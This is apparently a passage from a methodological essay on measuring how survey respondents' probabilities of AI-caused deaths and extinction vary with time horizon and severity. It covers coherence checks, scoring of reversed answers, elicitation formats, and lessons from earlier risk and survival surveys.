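Probabilities should rise or stay level from left to right, and fall or stay level from top to bottom. The grid contains 12 comparisons between neighbouring cells, six in each direction:

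| Comparisons | Sensitive | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, left to right | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Severity, top to bottom | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** | **2** |

Both reversals involve the 8% in the top right corner, which is the answer for a million deaths within 100 years. This is the broadest event in the grid, so its probability should be at least as high as every other answer, but two other answers are 10%.

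Comparing neighbours is enough to tell whether the whole grid is coherent. If every neighbouring pair is in order, so is every more distant pair of nested events. Any grid in order is also a possible set of beliefs. To show this, suppose we draw a number at random between 0 and 100, and an event happens if its stated percentage is at least that number. Each event then has exactly its stated probability, and no narrower event happens without the broader ones that contain it.

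A respondent who answers 10% and then 9% and one who answers 60% and then 5% both have one reversal, so a count of reversals doesn't show the difference in size. A better measure is the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent grid, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the answers. Isotonic regression finds this grid.

With a single reversed pair, the solution is to replace both answers with their average. For 5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, both become 4%. In the grid above, the 8% conflicts with two answers of 10%, so all three move to their joint average, which is (10 + 8 + 10)/3, or 9.33%. This creates no new conflict, and the other six answers stay as they were:

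| Harm from AI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one million deaths | 5% | **9.33%** | **9.33%** |
| Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 3% | 6% | **9.33%** |
| Extinction | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Each 10% has fallen by 0.67 points and the 8% has risen by 1.33, so the distance is the square root of 0.67² + 0.67² + 1.33², or about 1.6 points. A coherent grid has a distance of zero even if it contains many flat answers, so researchers should also report the number of flat comparisons.

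The projection measures how far the answers are from coherence, but the respondent may not believe the adjusted figure of 9.33%. If the 8% was a typing error, only that answer should be changed. Raising it to 10% would also make the grid coherent, with a total change of 2 points instead of 2.67. The projection spreads the change over three cells only because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones. It does not show whether the adjusted answers are more accurate than the originals.

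A fall from 52% to 50% is also the same distance in percentage points as a fall from 3% to 1%, although the second cuts the probability by two thirds. Paleka and colleagues avoid this problem with a score based on betting. Suppose a respondent gives 5% for at least one million deaths from AI by 2050 and 3% for the same harm by 2100. To that respondent, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $5 for 2050 and $3 for 2100. A trader could sell the respondent the 2050 ticket, buy the 2100 one and make at least the $2 difference whatever happens. If the deaths reached one million by 2050, both tickets would pay out and the payments would cancel. If they reached one million after 2050 but by 2100, the trader would collect another $100.

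Their violation score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee under a pricing rule that makes errors near 0% and 100% more costly. If N is the probability of the narrower event, B is that of the broader one, and N is higher than B, the score works out as:

violation = −2 ln(√(N × B) + √((1 − N) × (1 − B)))

| Narrower event | Broader event | Distance to nearest coherent pair | Violation score |
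|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 1.4 points | 0.0004 |
| 5% | 3% | 1.4 points | 0.0026 |
| 3% | 1% | 1.4 points | 0.0055 |
| 2.1% | 0.1% | 1.4 points | 0.0130 |

The betting score is better for comparing reversals between respondents because most estimates of extinction risk are low. But Paleka and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it scores at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving two rival parties chances of winning an election that add up to 110%. At that level, someone who gave a 5% risk of extinction by 2050 would pass with any answer above about 1.6% for extinction by 2100, so a survey about rare events needs a stricter threshold.

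### Noise and rounding

A person with a stable opinion can still give different answers at different times. Suppose a respondent's considered estimates are 5% by 2050 and 7% by 2100, but each answer varies at random with a standard deviation of two points. The answer for 2100 will be lower than the answer for 2050 about 24% of the time. If the two considered estimates are equal and the respondent can type decimals, this will happen about half the time.

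A survey can measure this noise by asking some questions twice. Suppose 12% of respondents answer at least two points lower when asked about 2050 a second time, and 13% answer at least two points lower for 2100 than for 2050. Noise could then explain nearly all the reversals. If 30% answered that much lower for 2100, noise could not explain nearly all of them, provided that answers about the two dates are similarly noisy.

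The gap between a question and its repeat should be as long as the gap between the two nested questions. If it is shorter, people may remember and copy their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The Consistency in Risk Perception task asks about all ten events over one year and then all ten over five years, so nine other questions separate the two versions of each event. An AI survey could separate its paired questions with questions about other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Spacing also makes it harder for people to adjust a second answer to fit the first.

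A respondent who rounds every answer in the same way can produce flat answers but never a reversal. Rounding can cause a reversal only when the respondent rounds the two answers in different ways. For example, someone who believes the risk is 4% for 2050 and 4.4% for 2100 might round the first to the nearest five and the second to the nearest whole number, and so report 5% and 4%.

The equations are more vulnerable to rounding. If a respondent rounds the probabilities of four exclusive categories to whole percentages, each may be off by half a point, so the total can be anywhere from 98% to 102% without any incoherence. Rounding to the nearest five can put the total off by up to ten points. Researchers therefore need a tolerance band, a range within which they treat a failure as rounding. For a total, the band should extend in each direction by half the rounding unit times the number of categories.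 Researchers should set the rule for its width before seeing the data, so that they can't choose whichever width gives the result they expect.

Heavy rounding can even lead someone with a coherent view to give three identical answers to the remaining-risk check. Suppose someone believes the risk is 2.6% by 2050 and the remaining risk after that is 4.5%, which makes the total by 2100 about 7%. Rounded to the nearest five, all three figures become 5%. The survey should accept decimals, and it can ask respondents who use only multiples of five whether they meant exactly 5% or something near it.

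### Finding misreadings

A respondent can also fail a check by interpreting the question differently than the researcher intended. Some people may take "by 2100" to mean "between 2050 and 2100". If they answer 5% for both 2050 and 2100, they believe the total risk by 2100 is 10%, and they have considered the horizon carefully. Others may divide 100% among the dates, as seven AI researchers apparently did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

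Simple factual questions can identify these readings. To check how respondents read the time horizon, a survey can ask, "If AI caused human extinction in 2040, would that count as extinction by 2100?" To check how they read severity, it can ask whether human extinction would count as "at least one million deaths". These questions should come after all the probability questions because they reveal the rules that the survey is testing.

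The grid above shows how much a misreading can matter. Suppose the respondent took its rows as separate categories, so that "at least one million deaths" meant a disaster of that size but no worse. The true probability of at least one million deaths is then the sum of each column, and the probability of losing at least 10% of humanity is the sum of its lower two cells:

| Harm from AI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
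|---|---|---|---|
| At least one million deaths | 11% | 22% | 24% |
| Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| Extinction | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Both reversals have disappeared. The fall from 10% to 8% in the original top row makes sense because, over a longer period, some disasters that had killed a million people would grow worse and move to another category. This respondent was coherent and believes there is a 24% chance that AI will kill at least a million people within 100 years, not the 9.33% that the projection gave. Researchers should therefore check how respondents understood the questions before correcting their answers.

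## How can a whole probability curve over time be elicited?

Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 may expect nearly all of the risk to fall before 2050, or nearly all of it after. Asking for the probability of extinction by several different dates shows which they expect. The three people below, answering at the end of 2026, give the same probability for 2100. The last three columns show the yearly risk their answers imply in each period, provided humanity has survived until then.

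| Expects | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk, 2027–2030 | Yearly risk, 2031–2050 | Yearly risk, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early danger | 4% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.32% | 0% |
| Constant danger | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Late danger | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

On a graph, the early-danger curve is flat after 2050, so respondents can see that their answers imply no risk after that year, and can defend or change them.

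An early date also makes a flat answer easier to interpret. Someone who gives 5% for both 2050 and 2100 may expect the danger to pass. But if they also give 5% for 2030, their answers imply that all the danger falls within the next four years. Few people believe that, so the respondent has more likely repeated a number without considering the dates.

Researchers can elicit a curve in four main ways. A respondent who ignores the dates or periods may repeat an answer under any of these methods, but the repetition implies something different under each.

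| Method | Question | What a repeated answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely is it by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100? | All the risk comes before 2030 |
| Fixed probabilities | By what year does the chance reach 1%, 5% and 10%? | The chance jumps from below 1% to at least 10% in one year |
| Intervals | How much risk falls in 2027–2030, 2031–2050 and 2051–2100? | Four years carry as much risk as fifty |
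| Two steps | How likely is it by 2100? If it happens, by what year is there a quarter chance that it has happened, and by what year a half? | At least a quarter of the risk falls in one year |

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

With fixed years, the researcher chooses the dates and the respondent gives a probability for each. The expert panel's questions about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 used this format. Everyone answers for the same dates, so their answers are easy to compare, and someone who sees no risk can enter 0%. However, the form must accept decimals, because respondents may want to give a probability far below 1% for an early date.

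When the probabilities are fixed, the respondent supplies the dates. In an example reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 2028 as the date by which there is a 25% chance of this happening, 2030 for a 50% chance and 2034 for a 75% chance.

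These thresholds suit an event that most respondents expect to happen, but not extinction, since many people think its probability will never reach 10%, let alone 75%. A survey about extinction needs lower thresholds, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and a way to say "never". That option would be clearer as "the chance never gets that high", because "never" alone might seem to mean that extinction will never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will ever cause extinction might then hesitate to choose it for the 10% threshold, even though it is the correct answer for them.

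People who think an event will never happen must invent a year if they cannot answer "never". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about when an AI system will be able to perceive and feel. Respondents who received fixed probabilities could not select "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those respondents' forecasts earlier and less reliable.

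Answers to a separate question in the survey show how serious the problem is. Respondents gave the probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among the public. If someone gives 25% to "never", their curve cannot rise above 75%, so it cannot reach 90% in any year. Yet the public's median answer for the year when the probability reaches 90% was 2075.

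In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some people typed "never" or "infinity" into a box meant for a number of years. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis. But this recoding helped only respondents who thought to type a word in the box.

### How much do the two framings disagree?

The 2023 survey randomly assigned each researcher to one of two framings for all their questions about when AI would reach various milestones. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for three set dates, while the fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group.

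*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. It estimated that asking when the chance would reach a fixed level, rather than what the chance would be by a fixed date, made the predicted time to human-level machine intelligence 57% shorter. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. One possible explanation for the gap is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will, while asking about the next 10 years leaves people free to answer 0%.

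The survey on subjective experience allows a closer look, because it used both framings with two different populations:

| Group | Fixed years: median probability | Fixed probabilities: median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
| US public | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2075 |

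We can compare these medians without fitting curves. If the median year for the 90% threshold is 2100, about half of the group thinks the chance will be at least 90% by then, so the group's median probability for 2100 is about 90%. The AI researchers who received fixed years gave a median of 70% for 2100. The gap is wider among the public, whose median for 2100 was at least 90% with fixed probabilities and 60% with fixed years.

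The two framings do not conflict about the near future. The fixed-year medians for 2034, 25% and 30%, fall between the other framing's 10% for 2030 and 50% for 2050. The clear disagreement comes late in the century, where the missing "never" option should matter most. Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the framings in people's median forecasts, but that test compares only the middle of the curves and can miss a gap near the top.

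No one has shown that the framing has the same effect on estimates of extinction risk. If it did halve the time, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 5% within 50 years would put it at 5% within 25. On the constant-hazard benchmark, that is equivalent to 9.75% within 50 years. The choice of framing would then change the estimate as much as doubling the horizon should. A test of whether people respond to the horizon therefore needs to use the same framing for every group.

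### Adding up the risk in each period

In the interval method, respondents estimate how much risk falls in each period, and the researcher adds up the answers. If a respondent gives 2% for 2027–2030, 4% for 2031–2050 and 4% for 2051–2100, the cumulative curve is 2%, 6% and 10%. Respondents can't enter a negative risk, so the cumulative curve can never fall. This also means the researcher loses any evidence of confusion that a falling curve might have given.

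The question must make clear whether the risk in a later period assumes that humanity has survived until then. The answers can be added only if they do not assume this. If they do, the chances of survival must be multiplied, as in the remaining-risk check, and the same three answers give 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 9.7%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the probabilities. Answers of 30%, 40% and 40% add up to an impossible 110%, whereas multiplying the chances of survival gives a total risk of about 75%.

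Respondents who ignore the length of each period are harder to spot with this method, because their curves still rise. Suppose someone enters 1% whenever a form mentions extinction. The same opinion would produce a flat curve at 1% with fixed years, a curve that rises to 3% with three intervals, and one that rises to 10% with ten intervals.

A researcher can detect this by dividing the same years differently for randomly assigned groups. One group could estimate the risk for 2051–2100 as a whole, and another could estimate it separately for 2051–2075 and 2076–2100. If the second group's total is about twice as high, the number of boxes has affected the answers more than the number of years has.

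### First whether, then when

The two-step method separates the size of the risk from its timing. Respondents first estimate the probability that the event will happen by a final date, then suppose that it does happen and say when. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability by each earlier date:

P(by an earlier date) = P(by the final date) × P(by the earlier date, if it happens by the final date)

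The expert panel used this method for the AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the experts' median estimates of its timing if it happens, which give a 25% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Assuming that "if it happens" means by the end of 2050, the implied probabilities are 62% × 25% = 15.5% by 2031 and 62% × 50% = 31% by 2035.

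The constant-hazard benchmark below runs backwards from the 62%, with time measured from June 2026 to the end of each year.

| Date | Chance if the event happens | Implied probability | Constant-hazard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 15.5% | 19.5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 31% | 31.3% |
| 2050 | 100% | 62% | – |

At a constant risk of about 4% a year, an event that happens by 2050 has about an even chance of happening by 2035. A forecast with that midpoint need not mean that the yearly risk is higher early on, even though 2035 is less than halfway to 2050. When an event is likely, it will often have happened before the later years arrive, so its first occurrence tends to come early. If the event had only a 5% chance of happening by 2050, a constant risk would put the midpoint in 2038.

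The superforecasters' 70% for 2050, with the same timing as the experts, implies 17.5% by 2031 and 35% by 2035.

Like the panel's catastrophe medians, the medians for 2050 and for the timing can come from different people, as in this example with three experts:

| Expert | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2035, if it happens by 2050 | Implied chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| L | 62% | 20% | 12.4% |
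| M | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| **Median** | **62%** | **50%** | **18%** |

Researchers should multiply each person's two answers before taking a median. Multiplying the medians gives 31%, which is not the product of anyone's answers. The median of the individual products is 18%.

For rare events, the method lets people describe the timing in familiar fractions. Someone who puts extinction at 0.4% by 2100 can say that half of the risk falls before 2050 instead of entering 0.2%. The method suits sceptics less well, because someone who answers 0% has no timing to report, and someone who finds the event absurd may struggle to imagine when it would happen.

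The method can also hide the fact that an expert is ignoring the time horizon, because the first step has only one deadline. An expert who gives 62% for 2050 might have given 62% for 2040 or 2100, and the timing question would still have produced a smooth curve. Giving randomly assigned groups different final dates would test this.

### From three points to a curve

Three answers don't give the probabilities for the dates in between. Suppose a respondent gives 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100. Coherence requires only that the figure for 2075 lie between 5% and 12%. A straight line gives 8.5% and a constant hazard between the two dates gives 8.6%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters much more when probabilities are high. If the two answers were 10% and 90%, the halfway figure would be 50% with a straight line and 70% with a constant hazard.

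Surveys about AI timelines have usually fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, called shape and scale. A shape of 1 gives the constant-hazard benchmark, a higher shape makes the yearly risk rise over time, and a lower one makes it fall. Zhang and colleagues report choosing the two numbers by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the person's three answers. Because only two numbers can be adjusted, the curve will usually miss some of the three answers slightly.

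To combine respondents' curves, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities at each year, while Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale. The median method was less sensitive to extreme answers and produced a steeper group curve, though both methods gave nearly the same year for a 50% chance. The median method has the same weakness as multiplying medians, because any one respondent may not have had both the median shape and the median scale.

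For extinction, the gamma distribution has a more serious fault, which is that it always reaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues warn about this for human-level machine intelligence, which some respondents may think will never exist. Most respondents probably think that extinction from AI will never happen. If someone gives 5% for the next 50 years, a gamma curve with a constant hazard that fits this answer reaches 50% after about 680 years, even though the respondent may believe that the total will never rise above 5%.

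A better model adds a ceiling:

P(by time t) = c × G(t)

Here c is the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is a curve that rises from 0% to 100% and describes only the timing. The model now has three adjustable numbers, so three answers are barely enough to estimate them. If all the answers are low, they provide little information about c. The survey can include a direct question about c, the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction.

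Even with a ceiling, a fitted gamma curve rises at every moment, so it can't show a flat stretch. If a respondent answers 5% for all three dates, the fitted curve will still rise slightly, and a reader of the graph would not know that the respondent either ignored the dates or saw no further risk after the first one. Researchers studying how answers change with the time horizon should count flat answers before fitting any curves, and publish the original answers with the curves.

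The same applies to the rules for discarding answers. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 people, about 4% of those who had answered the forecasting questions, because their probabilities were not "monotonically increasing". A strict reading of that phrase would also exclude people who gave the same probability for more than one date, even though such answers are coherent.

### What people say about their own survival

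Surveys about AI have published few counts of flat and reversed answers, but economists have collected them for a more familiar risk, death. The Health and Retirement Study interviews Americans who are approaching or past retirement age. In its first round, interviewers asked people, mostly in their fifties, for their chances of living to 75 and to 85, on a scale from 0 (absolutely no chance) to 10 (absolutely certain). Anyone who lives to 85 has also lived to 75, so the chance of reaching 85 can't be higher than the chance of reaching 75.

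Hurd and McGarry (1995), in *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, compared the two answers of 7,916 people:

| Answers | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Higher for 75 than for 85 | 70.1% |
| Both 0 | 6.9% |
| Both 5 | 4.7% |
| Both 10 | 9.2% |
| Both some other number | 6.6% |
| Higher for 85 than for 75 | 2.5% |

In total, about 27% of people gave flat answers, nearly eleven times as many as gave reversals. Some of these flat answers don't show neglect of the extra ten years, because people who see no chance of reaching 75 must also give 0 for 85. An AI survey will contain the same pattern, since anyone who gives 0% for extinction by 2100 must also give 0% for 2050. Researchers should report these respondents separately. In the retirement study, that leaves 20.5% of people with a flat answer above zero.

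A flat answer above zero about survival conflicts with well-known facts, unlike a flat answer about AI. If the chance of living to 75 equals the chance of living to 85, a person who reaches 75 is certain to reach 85. Only about half do, according to the 1990 life table. The answer scale explains part of this pattern, since someone who puts the chances at 98% and 95% has to round both. But 42% of the people who gave 10 for living to 75 also gave 10 for living to 85. Hurd and McGarry doubt that so many were that optimistic and think misunderstanding is more likely.

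These repeated answers are hard to see in the averages. People gave an average chance of 65% of living to 75 and 43% of living to 85, compared with 68% and 36% in the life table. The average fell by 22 percentage points between the two ages even though more than a quarter of people gave the same answer for both. In an AI survey, a cumulative curve drawn from the averages could look just as sensible even if just as many people gave the same probability for different time horizons.

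### Beans on a plate

A survey in rural Malawi used a method designed for people with little schooling and obtained far fewer flat answers. *Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi* (Delavande and Kohler, 2009) reports interviews with more than 3,000 adults in 2006. People showed how likely they thought an event was by putting up to ten beans on a plate. Each bean stood for one chance in ten, so an empty plate meant the event would certainly not happen and ten beans meant it certainly would.

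Interviewers first asked about going to the market within two days. They left the beans on the plate and asked about going within two weeks, without telling people to add any. About 94% of people added beans, 6% left the number unchanged and 0.6% removed some.

For the risk of dying, the interviewers used a version of the interval method. They asked people to put down beans for the next year, then told them to add more for the next five years and again for the next ten, though people could add none. Only 1.4% gave answers that fell as the period grew longer, and Delavande and Kohler acknowledge that this figure is low partly because of the design.

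Practice may also have helped. Whenever people failed to add beans for the longer market period, the interviewer explained that they might find time to go later and "should have added beans". People got this correction whether they used the same number of beans for both periods or fewer for the longer one, although someone already certain to go within two days had no reason to add any. By the time they were asked about death, these people had learned that a longer period called for more beans.

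The difference from the American survey could have several causes. A trip to the market is an everyday event, two weeks is seven times as long as two days, and the beans on the plate kept the earlier answer in view. The two surveys don't show how much each contributed.

The Malawian answers rose with the time horizon but were far too high. The medians implied a risk of dying of about 14% within one year, 37% within five and 54% within ten. Compared with the country's life tables, the five-year median was 3.2 times too high for men and 4.1 times too high for women, and the ten-year medians were 2.3 and 2.9 times too high. Delavande and Kohler suggest that people may have overreacted to the sharp rise in deaths from AIDS.

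The beans themselves may have added to the error, because each one stood for 10%. Respondents under 20 had a real five-year risk of about 2%. The nearest answer was an empty plate, but the instructions said that this meant being sure of survival, so anyone who wanted to report a small risk had to put down at least one bean. Ten beans would also be too coarse for extinction by 2030, which many people think is well below 1% likely. An AI survey that borrows the method would need a finer unit, such as 1,000 squares on a screen that respondents can shade.

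### Which dates, and how many?

The dates should cover the periods in which respondents might expect the risk to change. For AI, an estimate for 2030 identifies people who expect danger within a few years, 2050 covers the decades in which many expect machines to overtake human workers, and 2100 allows for dangers that take longer to develop. A final question about the probability that the event will ever happen sets the curve's upper limit.

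Calendar dates also prevent a common mistake. When the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked for a number of years, some researchers typed a year such as 2033 instead of 10, and Grace and colleagues had to convert these answers. The wording "by the end of 2050" avoids this and makes clear that 2050 itself counts. But if a survey runs every year, the time left until 2050 shrinks, so a lower answer in a later survey may reflect the shorter horizon rather than a change of mind.

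Each extra date adds a question for every harm the survey covers. With five dates and four levels of severity, each person must give 20 probabilities. Tired respondents may start to repeat their answers, which would create the flat answers that the survey is supposed to study. The AI Impacts survey gave each researcher only four of its 39 AI tasks, with three answers for each, and every task still received about 250 sets of answers. An AI risk survey could similarly ask each person for complete curves at only one or two levels of severity.

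It is unclear how much difficulty respondents will tolerate. Only about 2% of people in the American and Malawian surveys left the questions about their own death unanswered, but an interviewer was there in person. In Zhang and colleagues' online survey, 214 of 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions. That figure overstates how many gave up, because a technical error removed some questions from part of the survey.

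Respondents may also answer according to each date's position in the list, giving a low probability for the first, a moderate one for the second and a high one for the last. Their curves would then rise smoothly whatever the dates were. A researcher can check for this by randomly assigning respondents to two sets of dates that differ only in the middle one, such as 2030, 2040 and 2100 for one group and 2030, 2070 and 2100 for the other. If both groups give 5% for the middle date, the rising curves are weak evidence that people thought about how much time each date allows.

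## How should a ladder of severity be built?

Someone who gives a 1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 might expect smaller AI disasters to be common, or might expect none. Researchers can find out which by asking how likely several levels of harm are by the same year.

They can word such a severity ladder in three ways. With thresholds, the respondent gives the probability that harm reaches at least each level. With bands, the levels exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 100%. In a conditional chain, the respondent gives the probability of reaching the lowest threshold, then the probability of reaching each further threshold if harm has reached the one before. Here is one person's view in all three forms:

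| Harm from AI by 2100 | Threshold: at least this much | Band: this much, but less than the next level | Conditional: this much, if harm reaches the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one million deaths | – | 90% | – |
| One million deaths | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Deaths of 10% of humanity | 4% | 3% | 40% |
| Extinction | 1% | 1% | 25% |

Write Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ for the threshold answers, from the mildest level to the worst. The other two columns follow from them:

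- Bands: 1 − Q₁, Q₁ − Q₂, Q₂ − Q₃, Q₃
- Conditional answers: Q₁, Q₂ ÷ Q₁, Q₃ ÷ Q₂

Adding the bands from the most severe upwards gives the threshold probabilities, which are 1%, 3% + 1% = 4%, and 6% + 4% = 10%. Multiplying along a conditional chain gives the same thresholds, since 10% × 40% = 4% and 4% × 25% = 1%. Both methods work for any number of levels, except that a conditional answer has no meaning if the level before it has a probability of zero.

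The forms are mathematically equivalent, but careless answers affect them differently. Suppose someone writes 5% in every box that mentions a disaster and, in the band version, puts the remaining 85% on "under one million deaths".

| Form | At least one million deaths | At least 10% of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bands | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Conditional chain | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |

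This person's repeated number is visible only with thresholds. The bands produce a sensible-looking ladder, and the conditional chain gives a probability of extinction 400 times lower than the other forms do. A study of flat answers therefore needs thresholds. A flat ladder is hard to produce by accident with bands or a conditional chain, because the respondent has to write 0% in the middle bands or 100% at the later steps of the chain.

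The chain's main advantage is that people can express a tiny probability in familiar numbers. Answers of 2%, 10% and 5%, for example, multiply to a 0.01% probability of extinction. But errors multiply too, so if each answer is twice as high as it should be, the extinction estimate will be eight times too high.

### Eight risks on the same ladder

The oldest severity ladder that includes AI uses thresholds. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford. For each of eight risks, participants gave separate best guesses of the chance that, before 2100, it would kill at least one million people, kill at least one billion, and cause human extinction. The last column below shows the median for extinction divided by the median for at least one million deaths.

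| Risk | At least one million dead | At least one billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
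| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

For AI, the median halves between one million and one billion deaths and then stays level. The participants probably did not ignore the death toll, since people at the same conference gave natural pandemics a median of 60% at the lowest level and 0.05% at the highest. If the survey had asked only about AI, a reader might have concluded otherwise. Any survey of AI risk can include one or two other hazards on the same ladder as a check.

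The word "superintelligent" may explain much of the difference. An AI that could kill a billion people despite their resistance might well be able to kill everyone, and the question excludes accidents with weaker systems. One billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, close to the 10% threshold for catastrophe in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's questions covered AI in general, and its AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe.

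Missing answers could also have flattened the AI row. Sandberg and Bostrom left non-responses out of the medians, and warned that some of them may have meant zero. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0%, 0%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 2%, but if the two who believe it is zero leave the box empty, the median rises to 5%. People are probably more likely to leave a box empty for extinction than for one million deaths, which would raise the extinction median most. A survey should therefore ask people to enter 0% if they mean it, and offer a separate "don't know" option.

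The survey also counted deaths in two ways. For AI, wars and nuclear terrorism, it used the total killed by 2100. For pandemics and nanotech accidents, it used the number killed in the single biggest event. Ten AI accidents that each killed 100,000 people would reach one million on a total count but not on a single-event count, so the question has to specify which count applies.

### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

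A far larger recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used bands. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts, who assessed 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five bands of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

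The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability of causing catastrophic harm. These are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm. The average probability was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if governments and organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks.

What that figure means depends on the scale, which described each level for ten kinds of harm. Here are three of them, slightly shortened:

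| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to one million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
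| Catastrophic | Over one million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The financial column has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but they raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the task harder, but they could have closed the gap by extending the severe level to $100 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between the top two levels, and that choice could change the catastrophic share considerably.

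The scale also doesn't specify whether to add up losses across years. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with modest safeguards. A loss of $20 billion falls into the gap, but five years of such losses add up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

The thresholds at the same level are also not equally severe across columns. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would be catastrophic by cost and severe by death toll. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than one million.

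Combining many kinds of harm makes the top level easier to reach. If each of the ten kinds had an independent 3% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance that at least one did would be 26%. Real harms tend to occur together, which would lower this figure, though not to 3%. Saeri and colleagues say that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, so two experts with the same beliefs could have given very different answers.

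For a study of extinction risk, the most serious problem is the top level, which covers everything from just over one million deaths to the end of humanity. An expert who expects AI to help cause a pandemic with two million deaths and one who expects it to kill everybody would both put their points there. Readers therefore cannot infer the probability of extinction from the 21.5%, or compare that figure directly with forecasts of larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for catastrophes with about 800 million deaths.

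An average severity level loses even more information. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (the risk that developers or states race to release unsafe systems) both had a mean of 3.49, although competitive dynamics had a lower catastrophic share, at 16.6%. The intervals for the two shares overlap, but an average can hide a real difference of this kind because it treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic harm.

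A test of whether people respond to severity can use a ladder of deaths alone, with a second ladder for financial losses if researchers want to study those too. This avoids the rough comparisons that Saeri and colleagues had to make to put risks as different as toxic content and cyberattacks on one scale.

Even a ladder of deaths can have very uneven steps. Moving from one million deaths to 10% of humanity multiplies the death toll by about 800, and moving from 10% to everyone multiplies it by ten. We should therefore expect probabilities to fall further over the first step. Adding a threshold of 50 million deaths would show where in that range they fall.

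### Events that only look nested

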